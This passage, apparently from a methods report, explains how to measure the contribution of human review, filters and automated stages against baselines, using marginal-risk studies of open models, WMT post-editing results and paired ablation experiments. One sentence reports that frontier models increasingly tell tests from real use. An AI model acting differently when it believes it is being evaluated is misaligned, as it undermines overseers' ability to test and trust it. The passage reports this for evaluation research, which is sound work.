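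If the alternative is to send nothing, the company also has to decide how bad an unacceptable report is. Suppose an acceptable report counts as +1, no report as 0 and an unacceptable report as −3. Per 100 requests, the raw drafts score 70 − 90 = −20 and the reviewed reports score 82 − 54 = +28. The company would be better off sending nothing than raw drafts, but review makes the system worth running. If an unacceptable report only wasted a moment of the reader's time and counted as −0.1, the raw drafts would score 67 and the reviewed reports about 80. Review adds 48 points in the first case and about 13 in the second, even though the reviewer's work is the same.

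An older model is a natural baseline for an upgrade. Suppose that 55% of the old model's drafts were acceptable before review and 80% after it, and that the new model raises these figures to 70% and 82%. The upgrade has improved the drafts by 15 points but the delivered reports by only 2, because the reviewer was already fixing most of what the old model got wrong. The reviewer's contribution has fallen from 25 points to 12. The module-swapping experiment by Yang, Huang and colleagues similarly used a smaller model as its baseline.

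### Marginal risk and the tools people already have

Comparisons with existing tools are most common in debates about misuse. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) consider general-purpose models whose weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour, anyone can download. They define the *marginal risk* of these models as the extent to which they increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or older technologies such as web search. If a model gives someone dangerous instructions that they could have found with a search engine in five minutes, the marginal risk is small, though the output may look alarming.

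Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and biological weapons, and found that past studies mostly hadn't assessed the marginal risk clearly. They judged it low in some cases, such as the automated detection of software vulnerabilities, though they were judging the models of early 2024. For several other kinds of misuse, they considered the evidence too weak to decide. They were therefore mainly calling for a baseline, and did not find that open models are safe in general.

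*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of a method for assessing the additional risk from open models. An evaluator specifies the threat, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The evaluator then presents evidence of the additional risk, analyses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024), which applies the method to search, notes that it gives no exact criteria. Two evaluators could follow all six steps, agree on the size of the additional risk and still disagree about whether it is acceptable.

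The same reasoning applies to a safety filter. Suppose that 100 people each ask a model for harmful instructions and the filter blocks 90 of them. If 80 of those 90 then find equivalent instructions elsewhere, the filter has a catch rate of 90% but has kept the instructions from only 10 people. It may also have delayed the other 80, which matters if some forms of misuse depend on speed.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools, but points to problems with its use. Most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. A comparison on the day of release also can't show how much harm a model will do later, because users may fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) in ways that weaken its protections. Testing before release has become harder too, because frontier models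 increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The framework recommends defining explicit triggers for evaluating marginal risk.

A moving baseline can also hide a steady increase in risk. Suppose each of ten releases raises the success rate of people attempting some harmful task by 2 percentage points over the best tool already available. Every evaluator would correctly report a small marginal risk, yet the total increase would be 20 points. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that marginal risk will change as models and defences do. To measure the total, an evaluator also needs a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given year.

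### Why the raw model is not a clean zero

The raw model is what remains when a company removes its review and filters, but it is not an unchecked baseline, because developers train models to refuse some requests. Kapoor and colleagues note that the safety measures on closed models can make some research impossible. One group they mention simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, and had to use models without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed that speech.

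A company that rents a closed model usually can't remove its safety training, so it can only measure what its own filter adds to that training. Suppose the model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the filter blocks 40 of the 50 harmful answers the model does give. The filter's marginal contribution is 40 blocked answers. On a version of the model without safety training, the same filter might block 800. The company should use the 40 to decide whether to keep the filter, but a researcher comparing filters across models would need to know how many requests each model already refuses.

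The filter may also fit one model better than another, because engineers usually tune it on one model's mistakes. Suppose 100 drafts from the old version contain 20 faults of the kind it was tuned to catch and 10 of other kinds, and the filter catches 18 of the first kind and none of the others. If 100 drafts from the new version contain only 3 faults of the first kind and 9 others, the filter's contribution falls from 18 faults caught to 2 or 3, although the filter is unchanged and still catches about nine in ten of the first kind.

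Each new version of a model requires a new baseline measurement. Evaluators can't always repeat an old measurement, because developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, which Kapoor and colleagues criticise as a threat to reproducibility. If evaluators save the raw drafts, with the version and settings that produced them, they can at least score those drafts again with a new measure.

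### Correcting machine translation

The clearest record of what happens when the baseline improves comes from WMT, an annual machine translation conference. In its shared tasks, organisers give several teams the same data and score their systems the same way. The *automatic post-editing* task asked teams to build a stage that corrects the output of an existing translation system. The teams didn't know which system it was, and they trained their correction stage on examples that each contained a source sentence, its machine translation and a human correction.

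The baseline is a "do-nothing" system that leaves every translation unedited. This is the equivalent of the naive forecast, since it costs nothing and users could read its output. The main score was the *translation edit rate*, the number of words someone would have to insert, delete, replace or move to turn the output into the human correction, per 100 words. Lower is better. Bhattacharyya, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the WMT 2023 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing*, compiled the best official result from each year:

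| Year | Languages | Type of translation system | Edit rate with no correction | Reduction by the best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | English–Spanish | Statistical | 23.84 | −0.31 |
| 2016 | English–German | Statistical | 24.76 | 3.24 |
| 2017 | English–German | Statistical | 24.48 | 4.88 |
| 2017 | German–English | Statistical | 15.55 | 0.26 |
| 2018 | English–German | Statistical | 24.24 | 6.24 |
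| 2018 | English–German | Neural | 16.84 | 0.38 |
| 2019 | English–German | Neural | 16.84 | 0.78 |
| 2019 | English–Russian | Neural | 16.16 | −0.43 |
| 2020 | English–German | Neural | 31.56 | 11.35 |
| 2020 | English–Chinese | Neural | 59.49 | 12.13 |
| 2021 | English–German | Neural | 18.05 | 0.77 |
| 2022 | English–Marathi | Neural | 20.28 | 3.49 |
| 2023 | English–Marathi | Neural | 26.60 | −1.13 |

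A negative number means that even the best entry made the translations worse by this measure.

The 2018 results are the most useful because teams used similar methods on the output of a statistical and a neural translation system, in the same language pair and technical field. The statistical system, an older design that pieced sentences together from translated phrases, left plenty to correct, and the best entry reduced the edit rate by 6.24. The best reduction on neural output was 0.38. Chatterjee, Negri and colleagues (2018), in *Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing*, report that the best entry for statistical output improved 1,111 sentences and damaged 331, while the best entry for neural output improved 131 and damaged 77. The better baseline may not be the only reason for the smaller gain, because teams also had less than half as much specialised training data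 for the neural task.

The gain from correction seems to depend more on the quality of the raw translations than on the technology that produced them, as Chatterjee and colleagues suggested in 2018. In 2017 the statistical translations from German were already good, and the best entry gained only 0.26. Correction still helped neural translations in 2020, when they were poor and the best entries gained more than 11. Across the rounds from 2015 to 2022, the correlation between the edit rate of the raw translations and the size of the best gain was above 0.83.

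The 2023 round fits this pattern less well. No official entry reduced the raw translations' fairly high edit rate of 26.60, although one late entry lowered it by 0.86. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that about 45% of the translations were perfect or nearly perfect, and about 20% were too poor to correct. An average edit rate can therefore overstate how much a correction stage can improve the output.

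Professional translators also rated the results from 0 to 100. The raw translations averaged 65.86 and the best official entry 66.56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Translations that people had corrected averaged 83.76. Measured against the same baseline, human editing added about 18 points, while the best automatic correction added less than one. Only four translators took part, and each translation received only one rating, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

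A gain over the do-nothing baseline may not show that correction was worth the effort. The team from Microsoft and the University of Edinburgh, which had the best result on statistical output in 2018, had this doubt about neural output. In *MS-UEdin Submission to the WMT2018 APE Shared Task* (2018), they reported an obvious and easily fixed problem in how the neural translation system divided words into pieces. They guessed that if someone had put the same effort into that system, no correction system, including their own, would have beaten it. Nobody tested the guess, but it is an argument for comparing correction with a baseline that has received the same amount of engineering time.

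By 2025 the entries used large language models. WMT (2025) announced several baselines for that year's round, including making no edits, asking a language model to edit the translation, and translating the source again from scratch. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report the results for 6,000 translations from English into six languages. They used COMET, a program trained on human ratings to estimate translation quality on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. The best of the six entries raised the average score by 0.020 and the next by 0.003, while the other four lowered it. Translating from scratch with a mid-sized open model left the average unchanged.

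The winning entry retranslated sentences rather than correcting the existing translations. It used a quality score that the organisers supplied to choose which of six language models would translate a sentence again. Compared with leaving the original translations unchanged, this looks like a successful correction stage. A company deciding whether to buy it would also want to know how well those six models would have done if they had translated everything from the start.

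WMT (2026) lists no correction task. In a new task, systems identify error-free translations so that these can be released without human review. Other organisers still run post-editing tasks but compare entries with a different baseline. GGLab's *Sigturk Shared Task Eacl26* (2026) describes a task on English and Turkish scientific texts in which a small specialised model edited translations better than the strongest baseline, GPT-5.2. That result helps in choosing an editing model, but not in deciding whether to edit at all. The models were still much worse than human experts at following the experts' terminology.

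### Scoring output that has many right answers

All these results depend on how the text is scored, and a sentence can have many good translations. The edit rate compares each output with a single reference correction and counts any difference as an error, even if the new wording is just as good. In 2023, one team prompted GPT-3.5 to correct the Marathi translations, and it rewrote almost everything. The edit rate more than doubled, from 26.60 to 58.55, but the translators rated the output at 64.79, only about a point below the raw translations.

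References made by editing the system's own output add another bias. Human editors usually leave acceptable wording alone, so the corrected text stays close to the draft. Chatterjee and colleagues measured an edit rate of 16.84 for the 2018 neural translations against human corrections, but 42.24 against translations that other people had written independently. The best entry's rate against the independent translations was 42.26, so the small gain it had shown against the corrections disappeared. On statistical output, the gain was almost as large against independent translations as against corrections (5.67 and 6.24). The neural gain may have come from learning the editors' habits without making the translations better in general.

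This bias matters for human review because many organisations have no reference except the text their reviewers sent. If a hospital scored drafts by their similarity to the clinicians' final replies, the reviewed reply would get a perfect score by definition. The raw draft would score well whenever the clinician had changed little, whether the draft was good or she was in a hurry. A different model's draft would lose points just for using different words. For most language pairs in 2025, professionals translated WMT's references from scratch, but the 2026 references are edited machine translations or synthetically generated.

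An automatic judge can also favour one baseline over another. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic scores may be biased towards systems that rank several candidate translations and keep the best. If the selection program and the judge score drafts in similar ways, the program will pick drafts that the judge rates highly, including some that only look good. In the example of the company's reports, the best of five might then score 79% when a careful reader would accept only 74%, and review would seem to add 3 points when it added 8.

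Random variation is easier to deal with. A language model usually writes something different each time, so a team that reruns the model to obtain its baseline will compare the reviewer's work with drafts she never saw. If the team scores 200 raw drafts and 200 reviewed reports from separate runs, the standard error of the difference between 70% and 82% is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 200) ≈ 0.042

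The 95% margin of error is about twice this, so the 12-point gain could plausibly be anything from 4 to 20 points. If the team instead saves each draft and scores it before and after review, only the drafts whose status changes affect the result. Suppose the reviewer repairs 14 drafts in every 100 and spoils 2. The standard error is then

√((0.14 + 0.02 − 0.12²) / 200) ≈ 0.027

and the margin falls to about 5 points. Detecting the 3-point advantage over the best of five is much harder. With separate runs, the team would need more than 1,300 reports of each kind just to bring the margin down to 3 points.

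Judges who make mistakes also shrink the measured contribution. If a judge rejects a share a of acceptable reports and accepts a share b of unacceptable ones, then

measured difference = (1 − a − b) × true difference

With judge error rates of a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the true gain of 12 points appears as 8.4. The formula fails if these error rates change after review, for instance because polished prose makes the judge more lenient.

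Human judges disagree too. In 2025, two sets of annotators marked the errors in the same translations for 14 language pairs. Lavie and colleagues measured how much the marked passages overlapped, with 100% meaning identical marks. The overlap averaged 47%, ranging from 12% for English–Japanese to 93% for English–Maasai, where annotators often marked the whole text as wrong. The best automatic system's overlap with the first set of annotators averaged 13%. Yet the two sets of annotators marked errors at almost the same overall rate, 33.6% and 32.5%. Such annotators might agree on how much a reviewer had reduced the number of errors but disagree about which of her edits were corrections.

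A single overall score may also miss the main effect of human involvement. Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, compared four ways of writing peer reviews of scientific papers. At one extreme a language model wrote the review from the paper alone, and at the other a person wrote it. In between, a model either expanded a few criticisms taken from a human review or paraphrased the whole human review. The material came from 4,057 papers and 12,660 human reviews. Three language models judged the individual claims, with these results:

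| Measure (% of claims, except where stated) | Model alone | Model expands human criticisms | Model paraphrases human review | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names something concrete, such as a table or cited work | 4.3 | 14.4 | 23.1 | 23.4 |
| Refers to something a reader could locate | 14.3 | 18.4 | 27.3 | 30.7 |
| Is wrong (% of checkable claims) | 25.4 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 33.8 |
| Recommends a specific action | 21.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 14.0 |

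Claims with more human input referred more often to something specific, but their quality did not rise steadily with human involvement. Zou and colleagues conclude that people changed the source and grounding of the claims more clearly than their overall quality. This is consistent with a separate analysis, in which 28.0% of claims that originated with a person drew on knowledge from outside the paper, such as earlier research, compared with 2.7% of those that originated with a model.

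The error rates show how much the choice of measure matters. The model working alone had the lowest error rate, but it also made the fewest checkable claims. Taking the figures at face value, about 11 of every 100 claims from the model were checkable and correct, against about 20 of every 100 from people. An editor would prefer the model's reviews for avoiding false statements but might prefer the human ones for useful criticism. An ablation described later has a similar conflict.

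These figures warrant caution because the three judges agreed very little about correctness. Zou and colleagues also advise caution about the two measures of specific reference, though they consider those more reliable. They didn't test the usual form of human review, in which a person edits a model's draft, because people who know that researchers will examine their edits may edit differently, and records of natural editing are rarely available. Their study compares human ideas with a model's ideas, so it can't show how many of the model's errors a human reviewer would have caught.

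## Experiments that remove or replace automated stages

When the stages of a pipeline are software, an evaluator can get the baseline by rerunning the pipeline without one of them. Researchers call this an *ablation*. Some ablations replace a stage with a weaker or cheaper version instead of removing it, as in the earlier experiment that swapped an agent's modules.

### Reusing the first output

Imagine a pipeline in which one model answers questions and a second model checks the answers. An ablation of the checker has four steps:

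1. Fix the questions, the settings and the method of scoring.
2. Run the first model once and save its answers.
3. Send the saved answers through each version of the rest of the pipeline: with the checker, without it, or with a different checker.
4. Compare the final answers question by question, and count those that only one version got right.

The second step matters because of the random differences between runs discussed earlier. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variation in a model's scores into two parts:

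total variance = variance between questions + variance between answers to the same question

Giving both versions the same questions removes much of the first part from the comparison, because a hard question lowers both scores. Reusing the saved answers also removes the chance variation that arises before the checker, so only the randomness of the checker and of any later steps remains. For two scores A and B on the same question,

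Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) shows that when the evaluator scores L questions, pairing reduces the variance of the average difference by 2 Cov(A, B) / L. The reduction is large only when the two scores rise and fall together. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measured how much degrading images changed accuracy. Pairing reduced the standard error by about 40% for digital corruptions, but by less than 10% for the most extreme degradation, where the scores hardly varied from image to image.

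Wang gives an example with 164 programming problems and two models that each solve about half of them. If the models are tested on different problems, their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. If they are tested on the same problems, the threshold drops to 8 points, and it drops further to 2 to 4 points if the evaluator also averages scores over many answers to each problem.

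### Rejecting the right answers and repairing them

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) used the paired design to compare reviewer models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote one solution to each of 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and 52 were correct. Three reviewer models then read the same solutions without seeing the right answers. If a reviewer rejected a solution, it wrote a critique, and Gemini revised the solution once. The answers were all numbers, so a program could grade them without a judge.

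The three reviewers were the same Gemini model, a mid-sized model from a different developer (gpt-oss-20b), and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems itself.

| | No review | Same model | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct (of 100) | 52 | 58 | 64 | 52 |
| Wrong solutions rejected (of 48) | | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| Correct solutions rejected (of 52) | | 18 | 1 | 0 |
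| Wrong solutions repaired | | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Correct solutions spoiled | | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokens used per problem | 668 | 2,207 | 3,511 | 1,353 |

With gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, 12 answers changed from wrong to right and none changed from right to wrong. If review were as likely to spoil an answer as to repair it, the probability of all 12 changes going in the same direction would be 2 × 0.5¹² ≈ 0.0005. If the same percentages, 52% and 64% of 100 problems, had come from two separate runs, the p-value would be about 0.08, and Tanveer could not have ruled out chance.

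The gain from a reviewer has two parts:

gain = (wrong solutions × share rejected × share of those repaired) − (correct solutions × share rejected × share of those spoiled)

For the model that reviewed its own work, the gain is 48 × 0.85 × 0.22 − 52 × 0.35 × 0.17, or 9 − 3 = 6. For gpt-oss-20b, it is 48 × 0.56 × 0.44 − 0, or 12. The self-reviewer found far more of the errors but gained half as much, and its gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.146). Choosing the reviewer with the higher detection rate would therefore probably have been a mistake.

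Tanveer argues that a reviewer's capability determines which answers it rejects much more clearly than it determines how well the repairs turn out. The evidence about rejection is strong, since 17 of the 52 correct solutions were rejected only by the self-reviewer and none only by gpt-oss-20b. The evidence about repair is weaker. When Gemini changed an answer after a rejection, it fixed an error in 26% of cases with the self-reviewer and 50% with gpt-oss-20b, but there were too few cases to tell whether the difference was real (p = 0.096). The 6-point gap in final score between these two reviewers comes equally from 3 more repairs and 3 fewer spoiled answers, and it could also be due to chance (p = 0.238).

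The repair rates also cover different sets of problems. The self-reviewer rejected 14 more wrong solutions than gpt-oss-20b, and these may include problems that Gemini could not have solved even with an excellent critique. A cleaner test of repair would have both reviewers critique the same wrong solutions, including any they would have accepted.

The self-reviewer wrongly rejected 18 correct answers but spoiled only three, because Gemini kept its original answer in the other 15. In the three spoiled cases, Gemini followed the critique. If all 18 answers had become wrong, its final accuracy would have been 43%, compared with 52% without review. A reviewer's contribution can therefore depend on whether the next model follows its critiques, and replacing that model with one that follows them more often could turn a small gain into a loss.

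Tanveer compares review with no review, not with an alternative of equal cost. The version with gpt-oss-20b used about as many tokens as five Gemini solutions, though the cost of a token varies by model. A majority vote over five solutions might also have raised accuracy. The study covers only one solving model and one band of difficulty. A rate limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, which Tanveer counted as acceptances, so without the limit that reviewer might have caught more errors than the table shows.

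### Two stages in all four combinations

To measure the interaction between two stages, an evaluator has to run all four combinations (a 2 × 2 factorial design). Shin and Kim (2026) did this in *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* for a commercial pipeline that turns conference talks into question-and-answer pairs.

The pipeline first transcribes a talk. An optional rewriting stage then corrects the transcript by comparing it with two other transcripts of the same audio. A language model writes question-and-answer pairs from the transcript, and an optional filtering stage removes duplicates and rewrites or drops pairs that a judge model rejects. Running the pipeline with both optional stages, either one, or neither produced four collections from the same 40 Korean talks on medicine and finance, each with about 2,600 to 2,800 pairs.

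Shin and Kim measured these collections in two ways. Four language models and six human experts rated a sample of 200 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which version had produced them. Six small language models also answered 115 questions, given the three most similar pairs from one collection. Two judge models scored each answer as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1), and Shin and Kim call the average score *retrieval accuracy*.

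| | Neither stage | Rewriting only | Filtering only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality rating, language models (1–5) | 3.81 | 3.90 | 3.84 | 3.99 |
| Quality rating, human experts (1–5) | 3.36 | 3.46 | 3.46 | 3.58 |
| Retrieval accuracy (0–1) | 0.767 | 0.706 | 0.785 | 0.748 |

Rated quality was higher with both stages than with neither, by 0.18 when language models did the rating and by 0.22 when human experts did. Retrieval accuracy fell most clearly with rewriting alone, by 0.061. Filtering alone raised accuracy by 0.018, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy was 0.020 lower with both stages than with neither, a difference that could be due to chance.

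The full pipeline improved the ratings but not retrieval, and one of its stages probably harmed retrieval. Shin and Kim decided in advance that a change of less than 0.045 would be too small to matter. They got this threshold by dividing the 0.18 improvement by the 4-point range of the rating scale. The result for both stages fell within the threshold. This is better evidence of no useful gain than a non-significant result alone, but a company that cared about smaller gains would need a stricter test.

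The four combinations also show how each stage contributes when the other is present. By subtraction, filtering adds 0.042 to a pipeline that already rewrites transcripts, more than the 0.018 it adds on its own. Rewriting costs 0.037 when the filter is present. The interaction is

0.748 − 0.706 − 0.785 + 0.767 = +0.024

but its 95% interval runs from −0.006 to +0.053, so the effects of the two stages may simply add up.

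It is unclear why rewriting lowered accuracy. Changing the transcript makes the next model write new questions, and only 1.3% of the pairs produced after rewriting had a question that also appeared in the original collection. Shin and Kim therefore couldn't separate the effect of a better transcript from the effect of regenerating all the pairs. Filtering is easier to study because it comes later, and about two thirds of the pairs that reached it passed through unchanged. An evaluator who removes an early stage can keep the same inputs and test questions, but has to regenerate everything after that stage.

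The result also depends on the test questions. A language model wrote most of them from the corrected transcripts, so their reference answers could share wording with the refined collections. Shin and Kim therefore excluded the questions that leaned most towards one version's wording. With all 163 questions included, the loss from rewriting shrinks from 0.061 to 0.007, and using both stages raises accuracy by 0.023 instead of lowering it by 0.020. They set the cut-off for exclusion without looking at accuracy. Rewriting lowered accuracy at all nine cut-offs they tried, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

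The ratings are a good reason to keep both stages if a company sells question-and-answer pairs for people to read. If the pairs will be used as a reference for models, the company could save money by dropping the rewriting, which costs about 1.7 cents per pair, slightly more than writing the original pair. But the recordings were clean, and rewriting may help more when the original transcripts are poor.

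### Five components in 32 combinations

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) extended this design to five components of an AI agent: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection on earlier steps. Each was a block of instructions that Liu could include in the prompt or leave out. The main test used 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several articles, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much its words overlapped with those of the correct answer.

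With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, the agent scored 0.047 with no components and 0.210 with all five. Shapley values divide this gain of 0.163 among the components, and they are exact for that run because Liu ran all 32 combinations. The rounded values are 0.177 for tool use, 0.028 for structured reasoning, 0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning.

Tool use appears to account for almost all of the effect, but the tool-use instructions also explained how to submit a final answer. Without them the agent lacked both the tools and the normal way to finish, so 0.177 probably overstates what the tools themselves contribute.

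The value of 0.004 for reflection hides large differences. In that single run, reflection changed the score by anything from −0.072 to +0.107, depending on which other components were present. Liu repeated some combinations with nine more random seeds, which change the chance elements of a run, and ran all 32 once with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. The table gives the change in score from adding reflection, calculated from Liu's results:

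| Reflection added to | 8B model, first run | 8B model, mean of ten runs | 70B model, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | −0.072 | −0.040 | +0.072 |
| Tool use and reasoning | +0.054 | +0.005 | +0.050 |
| Tool use, reasoning and planning | +0.107 | −0.011 | +0.054 |
| All four other components | 0.000 | −0.004 | −0.057 |

In the first row, reflection harmed the small model's use of tools but helped the large model's. The harm persisted over ten runs, while the benefit was measured in only one. The last column shows that reflection helped the large model when added to tools alone but hurt it when all the other components were present. A developer who had tested reflection only by adding it to tool use would have kept it in the large model's full agent, where removing it raised the score from 0.372 to 0.429.

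Some of these interactions are probably noise. The largest effect in the first run, +0.107, became −0.011 when Liu averaged ten runs. An experiment that tests every combination can be wrong about most of them if it runs each only once.

Liu also reports that a simple model, which gives each component one fixed effect, explains 91.6% of the variation between the 32 scores and predicts new combinations better than a model with interactions between pairs. But a calculation from the same scores shows that whether the agent had tools explains about 86% of the variation by itself, so the simple model's accuracy does not show that interactions are unimportant. The model predicts well that an agent without tools will do badly, which helps little in choosing among agents that all have them.

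In every setting Liu tested, some smaller set of components did at least as well as the full agent with all five. There are 31 smaller sets, so some will tend to score well by luck. Tool use alone scored 0.284 in the first run, higher than any other combination, but averaged only 0.233 over ten runs. That was still better than the full agent's average of 0.177 (p = 0.023), so luck doesn't fully explain the result.

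The best combination also depended on the task. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the small model answered 22% correctly with tool use alone, 24% with all five components, and 43% with tool use, reasoning and reflection. Claude Haiku 4.5, a more capable model, scored almost the same on HotpotQA with tool use alone (0.396) as with all five components (0.398). An ablation on one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor. The three Llama and Haiku models tested here are also all well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

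### How often checks object, and what they prevent

*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that uses public documents, such as company filings and court records, to write tasks for testing and training AI agents. Each task has a question, a reference answer and a list of points for grading. The paper reports figures for both the activity of the pipeline's checks and the contribution of the whole pipeline.

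Before a task is complete, code checks that every quotation appears in the source. A second model derives an answer from the same evidence without seeing the first answer, and a third compares the two answers. Other models then review the question alone, and later the question, answer and grading points together.

| What each check did | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Code rejected a model's output for a quotation not found in the source | about 6% of outputs | about 9% of outputs |
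| Deriving the answer again exposed a defect in the task | 5.9% of candidate tasks | 16.2% of candidate tasks |
| Reviewers of the question returned the task at least once | 21.2% of delivered tasks | 5.6% of delivered tasks |
| Reviewers of question, answer and grading points returned the task at least once | 44.5% of delivered tasks | 24.0% of delivered tasks |

These percentages measure activity and have different denominators, so adding them would be meaningless. The last check returned the most tasks, partly because it was the first to cover the question and the grading points together. Without it, a later check might have caught some of those problems, and others might not have mattered to anyone using the task.

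To measure what the whole pipeline contributes, the team took 50 delivered finance tasks and gave their sources to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of the work in VADE. In a single session, it wrote a new question, answer and grading points for each set of sources. In 16 of the 50 new tasks, the reference answer was faulty or did not properly match the question, compared with 4 of the 50 pipeline tasks. The difference is 24 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 15 points.

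This shows that the pipeline's tasks were better, but not which check made them better. The direct method lacked all the checks and the steps that gathered evidence and built up the answer. VADE also delivered only one task for about every 2.9 proposed, while the direct method had to keep its first attempt. The direct method would have been a harder baseline to beat if it had written three tasks and kept the best. With as many tokens as VADE used, it could have made far more than three attempts, since a typical VADE task used 24.4 million tokens.

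The scoring method may also have favoured the pipeline. The team found faults by checking each answer against its sources and deriving it again, much as VADE does, so the delivered tasks had already passed similar tests. Human experts found substantive problems in only 12 of 186 delivered finance tasks, which is some reassurance. But they did not review the directly written tasks, so their results cannot be used to compare the two sets.

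A narrower experiment replaced one check. The team collected 133 defects that VADE had found by deriving answers again, and gave the unrepaired versions to models that instead read the existing answer and looked for mistakes. Two of these inspectors, working one after the other, correctly identified 76 defects (57%). In 15 cases they flagged the right item but misdescribed the problem, and they missed the other 42. Many of the missed answers were internally consistent, but the evidence also supported another answer that the grading points didn't allow.

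That result explains why a second opinion may be more useful when the second model hasn't read the first one's answer. It does not show that inspection is worse overall, because the original method had already caught every defect in the sample. Inspectors might have found others that that method missed. To compare the two fairly, the team would have to run both on the same unselected tasks and see which defects remained in the final versions.

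Another experiment used a cheaper model to redo individual steps of one finance task. The team restored the files saved just before each of 81 steps and had Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, redo only that step. Its output was usable without changes in 27 cases, compared with 57 for the original models. Later steps kept the original outputs, so the experiment measured the quality of each replaced step but not how much a worse output would have harmed the finished task. The standards also differed slightly, because the team checked Qwen's outputs directly but judged the original ones by whether problems had surfaced later.

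### What one task is worth

One lucky task can decide the result of a small ablation. *It's Not the Size* (Cho, 2026) tested a pipeline with stages for planning, doing the task, verifying the output and recovering from errors. It used Gemma4 E2B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card. Each version of the pipeline attempted each of 24 tasks once.

| Version | Full successes | Tasks scored | Reported success rate |
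|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 20 | 24 | 83.3% |
| Without planning | 19 | 24 | 79.2% |
| Without recovery | 19 | 24 | 79.2% |
| Without verification and recovery | 20 | 22 | 90.9% |
| Model alone | 16 | 24 | 66.7% |

The pipeline completed 20 tasks successfully both with and without verification and recovery. Its success rate was 7.6 percentage points higher without them only because errors in that run left two tasks unscored, which reduced the denominator from 24 to 22. The rate on all 24 could be from 83.3% to 91.7%, depending on how those two tasks would have turned out.

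Cho attributes the reversal to three web-search tasks. A limit imposed by the search service made all three fail in the full pipeline, while one succeeded in the version without verification. On the other 21 tasks, the full pipeline had 20 successes and the reduced one had 19. The web-search tasks therefore explain why both versions had 20 successes in total, but the reduced version's apparent gain of 7.6 points came from two tasks for which it had no score. These must have been web searches, since all 21 other tasks had scores, and they counted as failures for the full pipeline but were left out of the reduced version's success rate.

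Each of the 24 tasks is worth 100 / 24 ≈ 4.2 percentage points. Cho reports that planning and recovery each account for 24.7% of the pipeline's total gain. That gain was four tasks, so each stage's share is a single task. For planning, that task was a summary with a 200-character limit. The model wrote 193 characters with a plan and 248 without, and a second attempt might easily have reversed the result.

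If removing a stage makes the results worse on five tasks and better on none, an exact two-sided test gives p = 2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.06, which misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Six such changes give p ≈ 0.03. In a test of 24 tasks, removing a stage would therefore have to lower the success rate by at least 25 percentage points to reach the threshold, even if the result for each task were perfectly repeatable.

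A small number of runs can mislead as easily as a small number of tasks. In *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, Moutesidis (2026) studied an AI agent that looks for security flaws in deliberately vulnerable practice software. A pilot tested five versions three times each, and every run with the verifier appeared to score higher than every run without it. But if two versions are equally good, there is a 1 in 10 chance that all three runs of one will score higher than all three runs of the other. Five versions make ten pairs, so if all five were equally good, chance alone would produce one such result on average.

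Moutesidis then specified a larger experiment in advance, with ten runs per version. These runs could not share a saved first output because the agent starts its search afresh each time. The median precision of the reported findings was 0.471 with the verification stage and 0.353 without it (p = 0.0087). The main outcome, the number of findings withheld per run, differed even more clearly, with a median of 2 with the stage and 0 without it. But this outcome measures the stage's activity, and a difference was to be expected because the stage's function is to withhold findings. The precision result is better evidence of the stage's value, though it is provisional because a model judged the findings and human checks were still pending.

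A follow-up of 40 runs separated the stage into its two parts, a verifier model and fixed rules that act on its verdicts. The verifier accounted for the withheld findings. The rules alone removed no false findings, and there was no sign of an interaction between the two parts.

### Why a human reviewer can't be rerun

An ablation can show that an automated stage caused a change in the results if the pipeline versions otherwise match and there are enough items and runs. This method works because software can repeat its task without remembering the last attempt. Wang notes that people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, so repeat samples from one person are not independent in the way that samples from a language model can be.

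Model and human reviewers differ in experiments that vary what a reviewer sees. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models judge a saved record of an agent's work in full, then with part of it replaced by a short placeholder, and then with the missing part restored. Nobody reruns the agent, so any change in judgement comes from what the models could see. A person who had read the full record would remember the part that the placeholder replaced.

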